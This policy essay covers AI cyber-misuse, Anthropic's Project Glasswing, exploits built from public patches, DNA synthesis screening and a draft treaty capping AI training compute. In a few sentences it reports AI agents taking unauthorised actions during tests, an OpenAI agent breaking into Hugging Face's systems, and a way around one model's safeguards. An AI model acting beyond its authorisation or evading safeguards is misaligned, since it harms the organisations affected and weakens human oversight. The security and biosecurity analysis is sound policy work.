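In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes controlling the most advanced models of the day from controlling a particular ability. A government can do the first by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Keeping an ability such as hacking a power grid away from criminals gets harder every year, because the first model with that ability may need a world-class cluster, but a couple of years later a similar model may run on a gaming chip.

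Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land are enough. Inspectors would have to watch every landowner and would still miss some.

Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. She accepts that such measures can buy time, but thinks it is a mistake to rely on them indefinitely. She calls the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would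 recover from a major attack. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting capabilities.

Toner does not promise that this will work. The buffer could be too short, or operators could be too slow. Someone could also discover a technique that makes already publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer.

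### Who got early access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it was keeping from general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch statement, names 11 outside partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

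The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of FFmpeg code five million times without detecting the problem.

It is less clear how much the model added to the tools defenders already had. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. But earlier models were good at finding flaws, and Project Glasswing also brought a surge of spending on the search, so the credits may have mattered as much as the model.

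On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that had few representatives in the original group. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way was sensible, because fixing a widely used product protects all its users. But it left out most hospitals, local governments and small software companies, and Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

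Anthropic opened access more widely on 6 October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access. In a test of 50 cyber tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for teams approved for defensive work and none for teams approved to carry out simulated attacks. By then, GLM-5.3 had been available to anyone for more than five weeks. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had promoted it partly as a tool for the open-source developers and smaller security teams that closed programmes leave out.

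### How many flaws were found and fixed

Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reporting flaws to the projects' maintainers. It lists some of these findings in a public ledger, which the security company VulnCheck analysed in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

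| What the figures cover | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' high and critical flaws, to 22 May | More than 10,000 | No total given |
| Verified flaws of any severity from a survey of some partners, April to July | At least 129,000 | No total given |
| Mozilla's Firefox 150 browser | 271 | 271 |
| High and critical flaws reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| All of Anthropic's open-source findings, to 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

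VulnCheck calls the last row a failure. The figure of 217 is certainly too low as a count of everything the project fixed, because it covers only fixes marked in the ledger, which Anthropic updates in occasional batches. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its ledger showed 202. Neither figure includes what partners fixed in their own products, and Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total. Most of the 37,966 findings had also never reached a maintainer who could act on them.

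Even so, open-source repairs were slow. In May, Anthropic pointed out that developers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, that some fix flaws without announcing the fix, and that many maintainers were overloaded. By late August, the 90 days had run out for the earliest reports. Yet between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes.

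People still do much of the work between finding a flaw and fixing it. Someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design and test a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by 8 October. Anthropic then launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves much of the checking onto people who were already short of time.

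False alarms make this worse. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, judged six to be low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is unusually well tested, so a typical project probably has more real flaws left to find. But severity is exaggerated in other projects too. Garrity compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, and Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

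The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. But it could have published the number of flaws its partners had fixed without helping attackers, and that number would best show whether the head start was worthwhile.

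### The gap between a fix and an update

A fix does not protect users until they install it, and in the meantime it can show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, a freely available model, could exploit this "patch gap" in six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla had published the code for upcoming security fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. The model could use only information that was public when each version came out.

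GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six. In the tests, an attacker could read files on a Firefox user's computer once the user visited a web page. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total building a realistic test environment and running earlier trials. None of the companies providing the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

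The published fixes were not always enough by themselves, because attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a separate, undisclosed flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better model or set-up. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

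They advise software makers to assume that attackers will use a fix as soon as its code is public. Makers can keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the main release faster, and publish fixes separately when an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but the model needed less than two days. Keeping a program's code secret may not help for long either, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can learn from fixes to Windows.

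Attackers may already be working this way. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to rapid attacks on flaws that companies had already disclosed and fixed. They think AI may be making those fixes easier to study.

Updating faster also carries risk, because a company that skips testing can break its own systems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration within about a week in November, which may have come from rushed patches. An air traffic authority has much less room for mistakes than a browser maker, which can correct a bad update the next day.

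### Black October

In October 2026 so many serious flaws and security incidents became public that people began calling the month "Black October". The most important disclosure was php2shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Researchers found the flaws, which were about ten years old, with help from AI models, according to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026). On 21 October the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had not seen anyone exploiting them. On 26 October it said attackers were exploiting them and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

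AI helped find the PHP flaws, but this sequence does not show that the attackers used it. In one of the month's other incidents, a hacker used an AI tool called ARTEX. Others came from ordinary human error, and some involved AI agents that took unauthorised actions during tests or internal work, with no outside attacker. The damage from "Black October" therefore cannot all be attributed to AI.

The evidence on discovery is much better. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and the total for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the figure for 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. Project Glasswing's direct contribution to the total is hard to measure. VulnCheck could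 attribute only 442 of the year's published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5%, but partners who used Mythos on their own products may not have credited it.

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit without speeding up defence. He thinks this could be temporary, because AI may eventually install urgent fixes automatically without interrupting a website. Those fixes would have to be much more reliable. The Hacker News notes that patches written by AI can introduce new security problems.

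### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it predicted that similar capabilities would soon spread beyond developers committed to using them safely. It warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcaster Rob Wiblin went further, saying it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said attackers would have so many unknown flaws to exploit that "it would be chaos".

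Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, thought such warnings were exaggerated. But in his April Interconnects post, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that hacking was a harder case than earlier fears about open models. A few weeks before the end of October, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected a clear increase in security incidents but not a sudden change in the kind of danger. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and been public for over a month, with little visible effect.

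After php2shell, Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still saw a large difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

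Anthropic was right that the capability would spread quickly. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Project Glasswing launched, although the model was weaker than the best closed models at long attacks. The collapse described in the strongest warnings did not happen in the next two months. That is evidence for Lambert's view, but attackers may need more than two months to build a new tool into their operations, and victims often don't know which model an attacker used.

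The record cannot show what would have happened if the weights had leaked in April. Attackers would have had the model before the partners had fixed anything, whereas GLM-5.3 arrived after months of repairs. If no disaster followed, the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or the preparation may have worked. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. That fits either explanation, since the flaws may have been of little use to attackers or defenders may have fixed them in time.

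Google's figures are also inconclusive. They run to the end of August, and GLM-5.3's weights came out on August 28, so the model can't have caused the increase in exploited flaws.

Both predictions are also vague. Anthropic did not say how severe the fallout might be or when it would come, and Lambert's "fine" allowed for a clear increase in incidents. It would be more informative to know whether attacks were disabling hospitals or power companies more often, and whether investigators could trace any of them to an open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British tests, has been available to download only since November, so there has been little time to test the original warnings more closely.

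### What a few months can and can't fix

Open-weight models trail closed ones by an estimated four to seven months in hacking ability. Moody's found that flaws attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Poireault's magazine. Patching at that pace uses up much of the defenders' head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight model with comparable results on some tests took less than three months.

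Governments seem to have accepted that the delay is ending. In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action on AI-assisted attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets the call as a sign that the agencies no longer think they can confine these capabilities to well-meaning users.

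A short delay helps large companies most. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws Mythos found, which a small hospital could not do. Small organisations benefit when a supplier fixes its product and installs the update for them. They gain much less if they rely on old equipment that nobody maintains, or on open-source software whose volunteers have a long queue of reports. Companies using a publicly available Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own code. At launch, Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits for its model as in donations to open-source security groups. Credits can help maintainers write fixes, but they don't pay for the time needed to check those fixes.

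Anthropic, a private company, also decided who got the head start. It needed to keep the first group small because a larger one would have increased the risk of theft or misuse. But it had no outside body to review its choices, and organisations it turned down had no obvious way to appeal. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch statement that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

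The US government could overrule those choices too. In June Anthropic offered Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards, to the general public, while keeping Mythos 5 for vetted companies. Amazon then told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Techdirt. The export controls that followed covered both models, so vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 for almost three weeks because of a problem with Fable. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions deserve scrutiny because officials can use them for political leverage over companies.

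The security researcher Joshua Saxe would give far more defenders access. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers can already break into most organisations and will avoid closed models that monitor them. These are good reasons to give vetted security teams access sooner than Anthropic did, but less convincing reasons to publish weights, because defenders also have to repair what they find, and the open-source figures show how long that can take. Still, open models help some organisations outside the closed programmes. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

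Software is also an unusually favourable case, because a company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers. Preparing for biological attacks, by contrast, means developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and controlling access to dangerous materials, most of which would take much longer than five months.

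## DNA synthesis screening: control at the physical step

Vaccines and stockpiles take years to prepare, so governments also want to stop people from making dangerous organisms. Biological AI models, which are trained on proteins, DNA or other molecules, are hard to control because university groups in many countries build most of them. But a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can check an order before filling it.

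### Why compute rules miss biological models

A biological model might predict a protein's shape, propose a drug molecule or write a stretch of DNA. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. The few models with compute estimates used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

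Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is among the largest. It has 40 billion weights and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA:

6 × 40 billion weights × 9 trillion letters ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is about a fifth of the EU threshold and 2% of California's. President Biden's 2023 order set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded that threshold, but most biological models would not have, and it is no longer in force.

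An even lower compute threshold would catch more models without distinguishing the dangerous ones. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits biological models more than compute does. In several classes of biological model, larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones, according to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*.

The developers are also hard to supervise as a group. The United States and China account for most of the models, but 29% of those with known developers came from collaborations between countries. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that self-regulation is less likely to work among so many research groups than among a handful of technology companies. Academics usually publish their work. Of the models Epoch AI surveyed, 58% came with the code to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their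 weights. Developers restricted only 3.8% to an online interface, where they could monitor users.

### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI built its list by searching academic databases, which returned about 34,000 papers. It then used language models to find the relevant papers and extract the details. Its staff reviewed the 72 most prominent models and checked every reported safeguard by hand. Measures such as blocking harmful outputs, restricting access and leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data counted as safeguards.

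Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, and more than half of those were general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2, which the survey also included. Safeguards were documented for 95% of frontier language models and 1.4% of the rest. Of all the models, 2.5% had a documented pre-release risk assessment. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, an earlier Epoch AI count by Villalobos and Atanasov, found safeguards on fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The two surveys selected models differently, so they do not show a trend.

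Many of these models do harmless work and need no safeguards, so the low figure is less worrying than it sounds. But a safeguard on an open model may not last. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the published model, with modest results, according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

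### Which models people could misuse

In their 2025 Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the models that matter most. They found more than 1,100 biological AI tools from 76 countries, sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced. They scored each of the 57 on whether its capabilities could help someone cause harm, and on how mature and available it was (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

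RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the highest-risk tools were fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

The figure of eight in 13 comes from a small sample, and because the score takes availability into account, open tools were more likely to reach the top group. Chan and colleagues report a more informative result. There was no correlation in the index between a tool's potentially harmful capabilities and how accessible it was, so developers were apparently not holding back the riskier tools.

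RAND is now building a successor that will track new tools continuously. It plans to publish summaries, share detailed assessments only with trusted governments, and offer developers a calculator for judging the risk of their own models. This should help officials decide which tools to examine first.

Neither survey shows how much harm anyone could do with these models. Chan and colleagues found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. In the nearest result they describe, researchers used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people, and 16 of the viruses worked.

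### How screening works

A DNA supplier uses software to compare the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any worrying match. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match does not always lead to a refusal. The supplier can ask for an explanation, turn the order down or report it to the authorities.

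A DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing whether the customer used AI, which model they used or where its developer lives. The same check can therefore cover designs from all 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey and from models nobody has listed.

There is some evidence that laboratory work is still the harder part. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people, in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a different study, limited to computer-based tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Models have improved since then, and some researchers argue that such studies exaggerate the need for hands-on experience. AI agents can also direct laboratory robots through some routine procedures. But robots need DNA too, so screening remains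 useful even if laboratory skill becomes less of an obstacle.

Many suppliers already screen voluntarily. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has a common screening protocol. By its own estimate, which is now old, its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal of having more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. This goal measures the share of companies, regardless of size, rather than the share of capacity. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate customers can still get DNA cheaply and easily. They work for Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity projects that also paid for both Epoch AI surveys.

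### The new American policy

The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the Biden administration published a framework that would have required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether a new framework existed.

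The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains the policy's requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

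Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. NIST will now test them and their software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their own laboratories, so the government doesn't have to watch each one.

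Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a lot to do in a short time with uncertain funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed the policy, though he expects it to create a lot of work for university biosafety staff.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not bind private companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier may screen all its customers because running two systems is awkward, but one that sells only to customers without federal money has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy without asking Congress.

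### Pending laws and international rules

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Issued November 2026, phased in until October 2027 | Federally funded life scientists and the suppliers that want their business |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Before Congress | Suppliers more broadly, including those whose customers have no federal funding |
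| EU Biotech Act | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 | Companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the EU |
| UK screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Suppliers and users, who can choose whether to follow it |
| ISO 20688-2, an international standard | Published 2024 | Companies that adopt it or whose customers demand it |

The two American bills have support from both parties but will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them early in the next Congress into one law that would cover every supplier and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

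Screening has unusually wide support. In June 2026 the heads of major AI companies, critics of AI and leading life scientists signed an open letter, reproduced by HEAL Security, that asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Major American DNA suppliers have also endorsed a law covering the whole US market. They have a commercial reason to do so, because those that screen now compete with companies that save money by not screening. AI companies have an interest too, since a duty on DNA suppliers costs them nothing and may reduce the pressure to restrict their models.

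American rules can also influence suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the US market, without waiting for a treaty. As with the Brussels effect, this gives the United States little influence over suppliers with no American customers.

### Improving the checks

Screening cannot stop everyone, because some companies do not screen, benchtop machines let laboratories make their own DNA, and software may fail to recognise unfamiliar sequences. Laws that cover all suppliers would address the problem of companies that do not screen. The new US policy requires benchtop machines to refuse jobs that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

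In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that DNA suppliers' existing screening software missed. They did the work on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they told suppliers and software makers about the problem and helped them improve detection, although the updated software still missed some sequences. They withheld the most sensitive material from the paper, and an independent biosecurity organisation decides which researchers may see it.

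The study took much the same approach as Project Glasswing, but the fix was easier to distribute because a few screening tools serve many suppliers. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) later found that four updated tools performed well on a harder test, but said that new kinds of screening were still urgently needed.

One idea is to label AI designs when a model creates them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. A supplier could then tell where a design came from. This would help most with developers who already cooperate, and it would again require persuading hundreds of research groups in different countries to adopt the same practice.

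王 reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told *Science* that screening was necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

### When this approach works for other risks

Control at a physical step works only if the harm requires a physical input and few enough companies sell that input for governments to supervise them. Fake sexual images don't meet the first condition because the finished product is a file. Most hacking doesn't meet it either. An attacker needs a computer, but an ordinary one is often enough, and the seller cannot know what the buyer intends.

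Chips for training frontier models meet both conditions, so export controls can work. But DNA suppliers have an advantage over chip sellers because a DNA order specifies exactly what the customer wants to make.

Chemical weapons are an intermediate case. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers redirected a drug-discovery model and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. Anyone who wanted to make one would still need ingredients, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to monitor certain chemicals. But industry uses some of them in large quantities for ordinary products, so a suspicious purchase is harder to spot than a suspicious DNA order.

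The number of suppliers can also change. If benchtop machines become cheap and common, fewer laboratories will order DNA from companies, which will then screen a smaller share of the DNA being made. Governments would then depend on the machines' manufacturers to build in screening, which is practical as long as there are only a few manufacturers.

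## A proposed treaty to cap training worldwide

Like synthetic DNA, the chips for training advanced AI come from only a few companies. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, want governments to use this to stop anyone in the world from training more powerful models. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains a full draft treaty that would put the United States and China in charge. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers point out that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, and they would halt development until it is known how to make such systems safe, which could take decades.

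### What the draft would allow

The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Developers would need approval for smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP, and nobody would supervise runs below that.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | If someone repeated it under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for images of one person | 10^17 | No oversight |
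| Fine-tuning s1 | 10^19 | No oversight |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| R1's reasoning stage | About 2 × 10^23 | Banned, as further training above 10^23 |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned, unless exempted as safe |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Banned |

To get approval, a developer would hand over its training code and an estimate of the compute, and let the treaty's technical staff examine its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the data centre and agree in writing before training began. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical staff could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. A French start-up planning a training run a seventh the size of DeepSeek-V3's would need permission from both the United States and China.

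The draft would also require anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a registered facility open to inspection. Owners could still use their chips remotely for permitted work, including running existing models. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 would stay in use because nobody can recall them, but developers could improve them only within the limit on further training.

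Each government would enforce the cap in its territory, so the treaty would not need a world regulator over thousands of developers. States that refused to join could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them exceeded the cap, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, so the draft justifies such attacks as self-defence. Many governments would reject that argument when the target was a training run that had not harmed anyone.

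### Why the draft limits research

Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so it would take five years to reach the banned level on an unregistered cluster. But better methods would let the same chips achieve more each year. If methods improve by a factor of g a year, the time until one year's work on those chips matches a training run that needs T FLOP today is:

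years = ln(T ÷ (2 × 10^23)) ÷ ln(g)

| Yearly improvement in methods | Time to match 10^24 FLOP of today's training | Time to match 10^26 FLOP of today's training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 5 months | 1.5 years |

The lowest and highest rates are the ends of the range Barnett cites. The table probably makes the danger look somewhat closer than it is, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones. The treaty would also end the large experiments companies use to test new methods, which should slow progress. But even at a third of the lowest rate in logarithmic terms, the limit on cluster size would lose its value within a couple of decades, and the halt is supposed to be able to last that long.

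Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

The draft would therefore restrict research on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. The technical staff would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. A paper like DeepSeek's on R1 would almost certainly be illegal, while research on a specific use such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

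In the United States, this would face the constitutional objections that weakened controls on encryption. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret even when a private person comes up with it. They acknowledge that the courts never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. AI research is also a much larger and more open field than bomb design, and much of it has ordinary commercial uses.

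To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials could watch that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Barnett adds that watching people would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. This is starting to happen. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development the month before.

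### How inspectors would find the chips

Large data centres are easy to find because satellites can detect their buildings, power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. But a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building. To find clusters that small, inspectors would depend on owners' reports, sales records, informers and surveillance of the black market.

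The draft deals with the largest sites first. Its schedule roughly follows how long each cluster would need for a banned run, assuming the chips work with low-precision numbers at 50% utilisation:

| Cluster | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 |
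| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 |

This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it conflicts with the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster. It also leaves little room for error, because if Epoch AI's median estimate of chip smuggling into China is right, 1% of the smuggled chips, hidden in one place, could finish a banned training run in under two days.

### How inspectors would check what the chips do

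Finding the chips is only half of the job, because a registered data centre could run approved models by day and train a banned one at night. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a kind of bookkeeping to prevent this:

1. The operator records what every chip is doing.
2. Inspectors pick some of the recorded jobs and run them again, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results.
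3. They add up the chip-hours they cannot account for and check that too few are left for a banned run.

The last step would require inspectors to account for nearly all of a large data centre's chip-hours. On the draft's assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.3 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of them to rule out a banned run within that month. To rule out a run spread over a year, they would have to account for 99.7% of that year's chip-hours.

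A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Answering users' questions means sending text, which is very little data, whereas training normally requires chips to exchange much larger updates. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the site.

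Other methods need hardware that does not exist yet. One proposal would put a secure processor next to each AI chip to record what it does, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari is less optimistic about building such controls into the chips themselves, citing an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. The mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari reviews.

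Until then, governments would have to rely on human inspectors, who can count chips, install cameras and, as a last resort, confirm that a data centre is switched off. Ansari argues that the equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. International nuclear inspections similarly use seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

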